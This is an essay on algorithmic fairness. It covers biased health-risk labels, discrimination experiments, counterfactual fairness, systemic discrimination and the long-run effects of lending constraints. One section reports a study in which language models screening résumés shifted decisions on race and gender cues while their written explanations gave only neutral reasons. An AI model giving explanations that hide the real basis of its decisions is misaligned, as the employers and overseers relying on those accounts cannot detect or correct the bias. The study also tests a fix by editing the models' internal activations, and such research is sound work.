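They then trained three models of their own on different labels, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The patients it ranked in the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained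 on total cost.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

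Both sides of the debate can use this case. For the critics, it is a clear example of structural injustice entering a model through accurate data. Leaving out race did not prevent it, and nobody had to intend it. Neither a search for a prejudiced programmer nor a test of calibration on costs would have revealed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that the decisive problem was the mismatch between cost and need, not model bias in the usual sense, and that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure.

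Opponents of the critique can reply that the solution was technical. The researchers removed most of the measured disparity by changing the label and little else, without any reform of American health care. They also did not need to use race in the new model, so the change avoids most of the legal difficulties that separate thresholds create.

The opponents are right that changing the software can matter a great deal. More sick people could get nurses and appointments, which would also improve some of the conditions in which they live. But the 84% refers to the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients, not to the overall health gap. Black patients in the hospital's data had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients, and a new label does not change why they became ill or why they received less care. The case is therefore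 good evidence for the critics' account of where the disparity came from and against any claim that technical repairs are merely cosmetic.

### What happened after 2019

The paper did not name the manufacturer, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum, and Government Technology identified the product as Impact Pro. New York's regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. Neither this plan nor the 84% figure, which comes from an experiment, is evidence that hospitals received a better product.

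Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested another repair on the data that Obermeyer's team had released, which are synthetic to protect patients' privacy. They kept future cost as the label but removed past costs, race, sex and age from the inputs, which cut the predictors from 150 to 128. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Removing proxies helped here because past spending predicts future spending better than it predicts illness. In the loan example it did harm, because savings predict the outcome the bank cares about.

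*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests AEquity, a method meant to detect a biased label before anyone builds the full model. The study used records of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels. It concludes that AEquity can identify the least biased one from a sample of that size. But someone still has to think of a better label and collect the data for it. In June 2026, the health policy organisation KFF interviewed Obermeyer about the industry's progress in a podcast episode titled *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

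### When the decision-maker is biased

Neutralising an attribute works best when the decision-maker has been using it unfairly. Suppose the bank employs a loan officer who turns down half of B's high savers because of their group. B then receives 150 loans instead of 300. If the bank hides group membership from the officer, and the officer can't infer it from other information, 150 more people in B get loans and 135 of them repay. The difference between A and B falls from 550 loans to 400.

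Those 150 people had a complaint against an identifiable person, the loan officer, and hiding the protected attribute resolved it. The remaining difference of 400 loans comes from savings, so it would persist even under a completely fair loan officer. The same fix would not carry over to a model trained on the officer's past decisions, because the model could reproduce the prejudice through proxies for the attribute.

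For years, American laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that included race and gave Black patients a healthier score than other patients with the same blood test results. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that this calculation delayed Black patients' access to kidney transplants. Removing race from the equation removes that source of delay but does not address why people develop kidney disease. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

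### Removing race and gender signals from language models

Companies also use large language models to screen job applications, where there is no race or gender column to delete. A model can infer either from a name, a pronoun or a college. The simplest response is to instruct it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well such instructions work. They took real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest different races and genders, and asked models whether to interview each candidate.

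In simple tests, the instructions nearly eliminated any difference. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

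The models' written reasoning did not show that demographic signals affected their decisions. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read them would have found only neutral reasons.

Karvonen and Marks therefore intervened inside the models. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about Black and white people, and did the same for men and women. The difference between two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u along which the model represents that attribute. They then edited each activation v as follows, shown here for one direction:

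v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the average is 3 for one group and −1 for the other, b is 1. The edit then sets every activation to 1 along that direction, whatever name was on the résumé, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied the edit at every layer of the model and to every piece of the text.

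Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four models with publicly available weights, since it requires access to the activations. It usually reduced the differences in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. The edit also worked on anonymised résumés that mentioned membership of an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white, even though the researchers had found the race direction in an artificial dataset rather than in these résumés. They report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan reduced bias by only about half and transferred poorly to new prompts.

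The edit reduced most of the models' general ability only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three models and by 3.7 for the fourth. The edit probably does so little damage because, unlike the bank's lottery, it leaves the candidates' qualifications in place.

Removing the attribute also leaves unequal qualifications as they are. The experiment shows that the edited models treat résumés almost equally when they differ only in the demographic signal. Someone whose school offered no programming classes will still send a weaker résumé for a programming job, and the edit does not compensate for that difference.

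The original bias favoured Black and female candidates, so some of them would lose interviews if it were removed. By the standard of anti-classification, removing it is an improvement. A supporter of anti-subordination might regret the loss, but the advantage would have been a poor remedy, because nobody had chosen to provide it and disadvantaged applicants could not have relied on it. It appeared with one description of a company, vanished when the models reasoned step by step, and returned when the employer asked for only the top 10%.

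The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts usually lacked the detailed job descriptions that employers use. A model might also respond to untested cues, such as dialect.

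## Testing single decisions and measuring accumulated discrimination

Karvonen and Marks changed the name on a résumé and checked whether a language model's decision changed. Economists test human employers in much the same way, with correspondence experiments. They randomly give fictitious applications names that employers are likely to read as Black or white, send the applications to real employers, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a consistent gap in replies has to come from how employers react to them.

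This test suits the perpetrator perspective because it isolates one decision by one employer and gives the Black and white applicants equivalent schooling and work histories, no matter how much these differ between real applicants.

### How concentrated discrimination is among employers

The best evidence for pursuing individual wrongdoers comes from an experiment of this kind. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Earlier researchers had usually sampled vacancies from newspapers or job boards, so they learned little about any particular company. Kline and colleagues applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, every one in a different county, to average out the quirks of individual managers and towns. For each job, they sent four pairs of applications,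 each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name.

Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black names. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of companies wrongly identified to 5%. These companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

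A regulator with these results could investigate 23 companies, expect to be wrong about only one of them, and deal with a large part of the problem. This is a serious argument against the view that searching for discriminators is a distraction. Racial gaps were much smaller at companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers, so centralising recruitment may help the worst companies limit bias, although the experiment did not vary how companies recruit. The gaps differed little between the outside vendors that run hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between employers.

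But more than 60% of the lost contacts came from the other 85 companies, and Kline and colleagues could not rule out that all 108 favoured white names at least slightly. Their estimates suggest mild discrimination at most companies and severe discrimination at a few.

Experiments that vary applicants' names also don't capture what happened before the application. *A broader view of discrimination* gives the example of Uber, where researchers who varied drivers' names could find out whether riders cancel on women, but not why women drive in less lucrative areas or leave the platform sooner.

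### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) similarly ask whether a predictive model would have made the same prediction if a person had belonged to a different group. The imagined change involves more than a name. If race affected the person's schooling, and schooling affected a test score, the score has to change too.

To answer the question, a developer needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how some facts about a person affect others. A prediction is counterfactually fair if:

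P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual group and a′ is another group. X is the other recorded facts, and x is their values for this person. U is the background factors that nothing else in the causal model affects, such as how aggressively someone drives. Ŷ(A←a′, U) is the prediction that results if the developer sets the group to a′, keeps U the same and recalculates everything that depends on the group. Both sides of the equation have the same terms after the bar because they concern the same real person. The equation must hold for every possible prediction y and every group a′.

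Suppose that, in the causal model, Black applicants score five points lower on an entrance test than white applicants with the same knowledge, because they attended worse schools. For a Black applicant who scored 155, the developer estimates the applicant's knowledge from the score and the group, then changes the group to white and recalculates the score, which becomes 160. A prediction based on the raw score would change, so it is unfair by this definition, while a prediction based on the estimated knowledge would stay the same.

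Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show how deleting the protected attribute can cause the unfairness it was meant to prevent. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that considers the colour of the car and ignores race will overcharge members of that group. A linear model that includes race can separate the two reasons for choosing a red car, which removes the overcharge.

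They also used the method to predict first-year grades in survey data about 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that race and sex had affected students' entrance scores and earlier grades, so they estimated each student's underlying knowledge and based the predictions on that. The typical error was 0.873 for a model with all the data, 0.894 for one without race and sex, and 0.929 for the one based on estimated knowledge.

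This is a modest loss of accuracy, but the claim that the predictions are fair depends on the causal model, which Kusner and colleagues assumed to be true when they tested for fairness. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify such a model's equations, even with experimental data, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

Counterfactual fairness removes the effect of worse schools from the prediction even if no teacher or official meant any harm. This brings it closer to Freeman's victim perspective than a résumé experiment is.

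### Whether race can change by itself

The equation assumes that a developer can change a person's race and work out what follows. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this misunderstands what race and sex are. They discuss a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants per place. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who popularized such diagrams, treats the direct arrow as intentional discrimination.

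These diagrams rely on modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that a researcher could alter without changing the others. Sex would then have to exist apart from its supposed effects, and being a woman would mean the same thing in a society where nobody associated mathematics with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that such associations are part of what being a woman is in our society. They argue that the associations help constitute sex, as hydrogen and oxygen constitute water, rather than being caused by it.

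Catholicism is their clearest example. Many Catholics never go to Mass, but if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, Catholicism would mean something different, and a researcher could not claim to have changed one effect of the religion while holding the religion constant. On this view, race in the United States partly consists of the schools and neighbourhoods that people of each race can expect, and of how others treat them. Imagining a Black applicant as white but with the same upbringing therefore leaves out much of what race involves, and if we change the upbringing too, it is hard to say in what sense we are still discussing the same applicant.

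Hanna and colleagues make a related objection in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019). They argue that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person and so overlook the institutions and relationships that produce racial inequality.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) explains that even a developer who rejects these arguments has to choose which imagined world to use. For example, the developer has to decide whether the Black applicant's parents would have earned more if the applicant had been white. If not, the developer might change only how teachers treated the applicant, but if so, the developer would also have to change where the applicant grew up. The same model could pass the test in the first imagined world and fail it in the second.

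Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, and they treat changing someone's race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. An experiment that varies applicants' names makes one of these changes by altering the race that an employer perceives.

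This is a good defence of résumé experiments. The employers in the study by Kline and colleagues saw different names and contacted fewer of the Black applicants. That remains true whatever race consists of, and it is evidence of the unequal treatment that employment law forbids. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their criticism to most interpretations of such experiments. They have a point, because a name matters only through what employers associate with it, but the gap exists however we explain it.

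This defence is weaker for claims about a whole life. No experiment can show what a particular person would have been like with a different race from birth, and someone has to choose which changes to include. Bothmann and colleagues accept this and still defend causal methods. They present their fictitious world, free of the effects of protected attributes, as a moral choice that society has to make. On that understanding, counterfactual fairness remains useful because developers have to write down which influences they consider unjust, a list that the data alone cannot supply and that other people can dispute.

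The objection also doesn't apply to narrower causal questions. Researchers can estimate how a school's budget affects test scores, or how a first job affects the chance of getting a second, without imagining anyone as a member of another race.

### Discrimination that builds up across decisions

In *Systemic Discrimination* (2024; final version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Bohren, Hull and Imas use this kind of question to measure the discrimination that a single résumé experiment misses. They treat hiring as the last in a series of decisions, where earlier decisions shape the application the employer sees. Direct discrimination occurs when the employer treats people with the same application differently because of their group. Systemic discrimination is the part of the gap between groups that arises because earlier discrimination changed their applications. Total discrimination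 includes both, and they measure it by comparing people who were equally qualified at the start of the series.

Let μ(g, r) be the average outcome for members of group g when the employer judges them by the rule it uses for group r. For equally qualified men (M) and women (W):

Total = μ(M, M) − μ(W, W)

Direct = μ(M, M) − μ(M, W)

Systemic = μ(M, W) − μ(W, W)

The direct part is the difference in results when the men's applications are judged by two different rules. The systemic part is the difference in results between the men's and women's applications when both are judged by the same rule. The two parts add up to the total.

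Suppose 100 men and 100 equally able women apply for internships, and 50 men and 20 women are accepted. An employer later hires only people who had an internship, and it hires all of them, so total discrimination is 30 percentage points. Direct discrimination by this employer is zero because it applies the same rule to everyone, and researchers who swapped names on the applications would find no discrimination. An earlier version of *Systemic Discrimination* (2022) describes *Griggs* in the same way. Duke Power treated Black and white employees the same if they had the same diploma, but Black employees who could do the job were less likely to have one.

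If the employer discriminates too, the sizes of the direct and systemic parts depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose it hires only half of the women who had internships. It then hires 10 women and 50 men, a total gap of 40 points. If it judged the men by the rule for women, it would hire 25 of them, so the direct part is 25 points and the systemic part is 15. A researcher could instead judge the women by the rule for men. The employer would then hire 20 women, so the direct part is 10 points and the systemic part is 30. Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging the two results.

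The total discrimination a researcher measures depends on the stage at which they start counting. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical clinic, where a nurse writes up each patient's history and a doctor decides whether to recommend a cancer test. One economist gives the doctor identical files for Black and white patients and finds slight discrimination against white patients. A second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a much larger gap against Black patients. They are less likely to know their relatives' medical history because their families had less contact with doctors.

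All three results are correct. The economists disagree about when two patients count as equally in need of the test, which is partly a moral question. At the extreme, a researcher can treat everyone as equal at the start, so that the whole gap between the groups counts as discrimination.

### Two experiments on accumulated discrimination

For their first experiment, Bohren and colleagues returned to the car companies where Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gaps. Among applicants with no work experience, 25.6% of those with white names received a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the figures were 31% and 27%. A researcher who tested only experienced applicants would conclude that discrimination was fairly mild.

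But Black applicants are less likely to get the first job that provides the experience. To estimate this effect, Bohren and colleagues counted local vacancies and asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to an offer. Their answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it. In a town with the median number of vacancies, total discrimination against applicants for a second job was about twice the direct discrimination.

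A rough calculation from these figures shows why the number of vacancies in a town matters. If each application has an independent chance of success, an inexperienced applicant gets the job about 14% of the time with a white name and 7% with a Black name. With one vacancy, the gap in who gains experience is about 7 points. With the median of eight vacancies, about 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants find a first job, a gap of 25 points. With 40 vacancies, nearly everyone finds one and the gap shrinks to about 5 points. Bohren and colleagues conclude that action against discrimination in first jobs would help most in towns with a middling number of vacancies.

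The estimate is less direct than the one by Kline and colleagues. The fictitious applicants never worked anywhere, so the systemic part comes from combining callbacks with vacancy counts and managers' survey answers.

The second experiment used letters of recommendation. Real letters describe people with different records, so Bohren and colleagues had a language model write letters from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. The letters differed in ways that earlier researchers had found in letters written by people. For example, one said Matthew "independently spearheaded projects", and another said Emily "reliably developed and maintained software applications". The researchers then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates for jobs in science and technology.

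Some managers saw a man's name with a letter written for a man. Others saw a woman's name with the same letter, changed only in its name and pronouns, and the difference in ratings was small and not statistically significant. But when a woman's name came with a letter written for a woman, managers rated their likelihood of hiring her 0.286 standard deviations lower than for the man, and the expected wage was 0.314 standard deviations lower. Nearly all of the discrimination came from the letters. Bohren and colleagues also measured how often the letters used language about ability, leadership and similar qualities. These measures explained almost none of the gap, so an employer who searched the letters for such language could easily have missed the problem.

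Telling decision-makers about earlier discrimination may not help much. In an experiment reported in the earlier version, hiring managers learned that Black applicants had less work experience partly because other employers had rejected them. The managers still rated those applicants about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, mostly because of the missing experience.

These methods can measure the kind of chain that Freeman thought a victim could hardly ever prove in court, though only for a group on average. They still partly involve a search for wrongdoers. In the internship example, the employer does not discriminate directly, but the internship firms do, and a regulator could pursue them. The measure captures less of a disadvantage that did not result from a discriminatory decision, unless the researcher chooses to count every difference between the groups.

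### Evidence that depends on injustice

*Evidence Without Injustice* avoids the dispute over changing race by leaving everyone's race as it is and imagining a society without a particular injustice. It then asks whether the data would still be good evidence of what the algorithm is meant to detect or predict.

To apply the test, an evaluator first identifies the mechanism that makes the data informative, then decides whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. If it is, the evaluator imagines a similar world without it. The data pass if they would still be informative in that world and fail otherwise.

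The paper's two policing systems show why this differs from earlier tests. One uses evenly spaced cameras to locate reported crimes, and the other forecasts crime from past records. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where more innocent people are then stopped or hurt. The two seem morally different, and equalising error rates would not change that. Counterfactual fairness would not distinguish them either, because a neighbourhood's racial makeup is linked to its crime rate, and so to what both systems report.

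The camera passes the new test because it records a person at the scene through light and lenses, which would work the same way in a just city. The forecast fails because it relies on crime recurring in the same places, which the paper traces to redlining (the refusal of loans in minority neighbourhoods), segregation, underfunded schools and concentrated poverty. Without that history, the police could learn much less from past crimes about where to expect the next one. Some forecasts do pass. Pickpockets would work in crowded stations in a just society too, so it is reasonable to use past thefts to decide how many officers to send there.

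If a prediction fails the test, that is a reason for caution about punitive uses, such as extra patrols, but it strengthens the case for supportive ones, such as better street lighting. The paper applies the same idea to medicine. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a scarce drug will not help a patient who has unstable housing and may miss appointments. This prediction fails the test, and the hospital should offer transport or help with housing before it considers withholding the drug. Now suppose the drug works less well because the patient has diabetes. This prediction passes, even if poverty contributed to the diabetes, because the drug would work equally badly for a diabetic patient in a just world.

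The test is hard to apply when several mechanisms operate at once. Previous convictions might predict new crimes partly because of a person's character, partly because poverty persists, and partly because the police watch some people more closely. *Evidence Without Injustice* requires only reasonable confidence about what a just world would be like, since nobody can be certain. That standard can settle the case of a camera or a postcode, but not that of a criminal record that would lose an unknown share of its value in a just world. The paper concludes that historical crime data fail the test because their value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies. A great deal of social data will fail if any such dependence is enough, but most will pass if they only have to remain somewhat informative.

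It is also unclear how much history to remove. A world without one biased police unit is easy to imagine, but a United States that never had segregation would differ from ours in so many ways that it hardly counts as similar. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection then returns in a weaker form. The paper replies that some mechanisms, such as the physics of a camera, clearly do not depend on injustice. This answers the objection for the camera, but helps little with income or employment history.

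Data can also pass the test and still perpetuate an old injustice. In the earlier loan example, savings would probably help predict repayment in a just society, since they help people keep paying after losing a job. The bank's savings data would therefore pass, even though exclusion from home ownership lowered group B's savings. If the data did fail, the bank would have to decide whether its use of them was punitive or supportive, and a credit score is both, because it determines who gets a loan and who is refused one.

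## What fairness constraints do over time when groups start unequal

Someone who repays a loan builds a credit record and can borrow more easily next time, while someone who defaults may be shut out for years. If a bank approves two groups at equal rates today, the gap between them may widen or narrow by the time they next apply, depending on how many borrowers in each group repay.

### One round of lending

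Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a simple model that several later papers have adapted. Each group has its own distribution of credit scores, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. The bank sets a threshold for each group and lends to everyone above it. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, while people without a loan keep the score they had. If ρ(x) is the probability that someone with score x repays, the expected change in a borrower's score is

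Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the change after a default. The average score of the whole group then changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan.

As the bank lends to more of a group, starting with the highest scores, the group's average score rises at first because the early borrowers usually repay. The average peaks when the next borrower's score is no longer expected to rise, and then it declines. If the bank keeps lending, the average can end up below where it started, which Liu and colleagues call "active harm". They use "relative harm" for cases where the average rises, but by less than it would have if the bank cared only about profit.

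"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" assumes that the bank is more cautious than its borrowers need it to be, since it loses the whole loan in a default but earns only interest on a repayment. Under that assumption, a profit-seeking bank never lowers a group's average credit score, though it may lend far less than the amount that would raise the score most. A fairness constraint that makes the bank lend more to the disadvantaged group can bring lending closer to that amount or push it far beyond.

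### The loan example one round later

In the earlier loan example, the bank could lend only to group B's 300 high savers, who repay 90% of the time, or equalise approvals by also lending to 200 low savers, who repay 50% of the time. Suppose that repaying adds 1 point to a credit score and defaulting removes 2. The high savers gain 270 points and lose 60, a total of 210. The low savers gain 100 and lose 200, which reduces B's total to 110. Equalising approvals gives B 200 more loans but about half the improvement in its credit, which is relative harm. Active harm, a net fall in B's credit scores, would begin if the bank lent to more than 420 low savers.

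If the low savers instead repay 80% of the time, they gain 160 points and lose 80, so B's total rises to 290. They break even when their repayment rate p satisfies p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3.

The bank approves the same people and satisfies demographic parity in both cases. Whether the extra loans help depends on things like wages, interest rates and illness, which the constraint does not control.

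The gap between the groups can also be a misleading measure of success. Equal approvals reduce group A's gain from 490 points to 350, because 200 of its high savers no longer get loans. If B's low savers repay half the time, A pulls ahead by 240 points instead of 280. The gap grows more slowly under the constraint, but both groups end up with fewer points than they would have without it.

Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal using real credit scores and repayment data. They used 301,536 scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, and assumed that a repayment adds 75 points and a default removes 150. If a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned it, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. If a default cost ten times as much, parity did not lower it, because the bank reduced the approval rate it applied to every group.

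Parity is especially likely to cause too much lending when the disadvantaged group is small. The bank then loses little by approving more of that group and a lot by approving less of the majority, so it sets the common rate close to the one it would choose for the majority alone. Liu and colleagues also tested equality of opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates but not equal false positive rates. It did not cause active harm in the credit simulation, but it can under other conditions. It can also lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint.

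They suggest that a bank that wants to help a group could directly maximise the group's expected improvement, up to a limit on lost profit. In the loan example, the bank would not lend to the low savers if 50% of them repaid, but would lend to as many as it could afford if 80% did. It would need to know which rate was correct.

### What the bank learns from its own decisions

Lam points out that the outcome of a decision can become part of the data for later decisions, which creates a feedback loop. In lending, this data is incomplete because rejected applicants have no chance to show that they would have repaid. If a bank lends only to high savers, its belief that low savers repay half the time could be badly out of date, and its own records would never show this. With equal approvals, it would lend to 200 low savers and could see whether 100 repaid, as it expected, or 160. This is an advantage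 of the constraint, though the borrowers who default are harmed.

Liu and colleagues show that the case for fairness constraints is stronger when a bank underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays. The bank then lends the group too little, so there is more room for extra loans to help.

Applicants respond to decisions too. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lender that learns by trial and error from 12,000 men and 12,000 women. The men start out wealthier, and people apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently had loans approved. A lender that only sought profit ended with a wealth gap of 1,181 in the simulation's units. Penalising it for unequal true positive rates left a gap of 1,087, a difference well within the variation between runs. The lender soon met the fairness target, and approval rates stayed fair for the women who still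 applied, but men were applying four times as often as women and receiving four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at about 5 to 7% and then fell to 1.8%.

When Palit and colleagues penalised the lender for the wealth gap itself, the gap shrank to 46.5, and the lender kept about two thirds of its maximum profit. They conclude that fairness over time requires measuring outcomes instead of decisions, but two other lenders, which tried to raise the poorer group's wealth or the two groups' combined wealth, ended with larger gaps than the profit-seeking lender. Defaulting also doesn't hurt borrowers in this simulation, so the simulation can't show the harm that bad loans do in Liu's model.

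### Changing the cost of a default

All these lenders take the consequences of a default as given. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, treat them as something a policymaker can change. In their model, each applicant has a probability π of paying on time. A borrower's probability rises by k after a timely payment and falls by ck after a late one, so c measures how severe the penalty is. The expected change is

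k[π − c(1 − π)]

which is zero when π = c/(1 + c). If c is 2, as in the loan example, the break-even point is again two thirds.

Zhang and Hosoi assume the lender must use the same threshold for everyone, as American law generally requires. Lending to everyone above the break-even point is then best for both groups in a single round. But if the advantaged group has a larger share of its members above every level of π, it gains at least as much as the other group, so the gap does not narrow unless people reach the model's upper limit. Any other shared threshold can narrow the gap only by making the advantaged group worse off without helping the disadvantaged one.

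They also make the stronger claim that no shared threshold can narrow the gap at all under these conditions. This seems to be wrong. Suppose everyone in the advantaged group pays on time 60% of the time, everyone in the other group does so 40% of the time, and the threshold is 50%. With c at 2, only the advantaged group gets loans, and it loses from them on average, so the gap narrows even though neither group is better off.

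For Zhang and Hosoi, a structural intervention changes how a decision affects people's lives. Their main example is reducing c, either for everyone or only for the disadvantaged group. A credit agency could lower scores less after one late payment, or a mortgage lender could let borrowers pause payments in a crisis. The equivalent for tenants would be preventing eviction over one missed rent payment.

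In the loan example, if a default removes 1 point instead of 2, the break-even repayment rate falls from two thirds to one half, and lending to B's low savers under the fairness constraint no longer lowers B's total.

| Lending rule | Points lost per default | Low savers' repayment rate | A's gain | B's gain | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High savers only | 2 | 50% | 490 | 210 | 280 |
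| Equal approvals | 2 | 50% | 350 | 110 | 240 |
| Equal approvals | 2 | 80% | 350 | 290 | 60 |
| High savers only | 1 | 50% | 560 | 240 | 320 |
| Equal approvals | 1 | 50% | 400 | 240 | 160 |

A smaller penalty without the constraint helps both groups but makes the gap between them grow faster, because A has more borrowers who benefit. When the lender must also approve both groups at equal rates, the gap grows by only 160 points and B gains more than it did originally. In this case, the structural change and the fairness constraint work better together than either does alone.

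In their simulations, Zhang and Hosoi compared changing only the threshold with reducing the penalty for everyone or for the disadvantaged group alone. The best choice depended on the groups' starting points and how much weight the policymaker gave equality. When equality mattered most, changing only the threshold often ranked best, because it closed the gap by pulling the advantaged group down. Reducing the penalty for the disadvantaged group alone ranked best more often when overall improvement mattered most. These rankings are only illustrative, because the formula behind them, as printed, counts any change in a group's average, even a decline, as a benefit.

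Zhang and Hosoi then estimated the risk of late payment for mortgage applicants in Massachusetts in 2021. White applicants had the more favourable distribution throughout, as their result about thresholds requires. When the penalty for paying late was smaller than the reward for paying on time, both groups converged on repaying with certainty, and no intervention made much difference. When the penalty was larger and the policymaker could reduce it substantially, reducing it for everyone worked best.

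The model leaves out two likely side effects. Borrowers might pay late more often if it cost them less, and lenders might respond by charging more. The proof about thresholds also does not cover a bank that sets a separate threshold for each group, as the bank in the loan example does.

### When parity does reduce inequality

Separate thresholds can help if a profit-seeking bank rejects people who would benefit from a loan. If the bank needs an 83% chance of repayment to break even and borrowers need only 67%, the bank can raise the disadvantaged group's average score by lowering its threshold for that group. In the loan example, nobody's chance of repayment falls between these two figures when low savers repay half the time, but all the low savers fall between them when they repay 80% of the time.

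In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when the bank would benefit too. Lending to an applicant just below its threshold costs the bank very little on average, and a borrower who repays comes back as a better customer. They prove that such a bank can do better by giving fairness more weight, if the fairness rule lowers the worst-off group's rejection rate without raising any other group's. In a simulation with credit scores, the best threshold for Black applicants was about 655 for a bank that ignored later rounds. Lowering that threshold to about 580 left the bank better off after one round, and the threshold for white applicants stayed the same.

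A rule that equalised rejection rates did worse. It raised the threshold for white applicants from around 600 to 700, and the bank lost more from turning them away than it gained from its new Black borrowers.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a bank's accuracy can improve because its borrowers are worse off. In a version where scores could only fall, more lending led to more defaults among Black applicants. As their chances of repaying fell, the bank rejected them, which counted as correct by its own standard and raised its measured accuracy.

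Parity can also close a gap between groups over many rounds. *Dynamic fairness* (2019) describes a model in which equal selection rates make a gap of zero the only stable result. Each group loses a fixed share of its existing score every round, and equal selection adds the same number of points to each group. If the share is 10%, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 18, then to 16.2, and continues toward zero.

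Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, show that the long-term effects of parity depend on how an institution reaches it. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are qualified for college. A college can admit 40% of each group by turning away a third of the qualified applicants in the first, or admit 60% of each by also taking a third of the unqualified applicants in the second. Under fairly general assumptions, turning away qualified people eventually makes the groups equal, but possibly at a lower level of qualification. Admitting more people may fail to make them equal, but if it succeeds, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the policy. The college's preference between the two methods depends on the sizes of the groups and on how much it gains from a qualified student and loses from an unqualified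 one.

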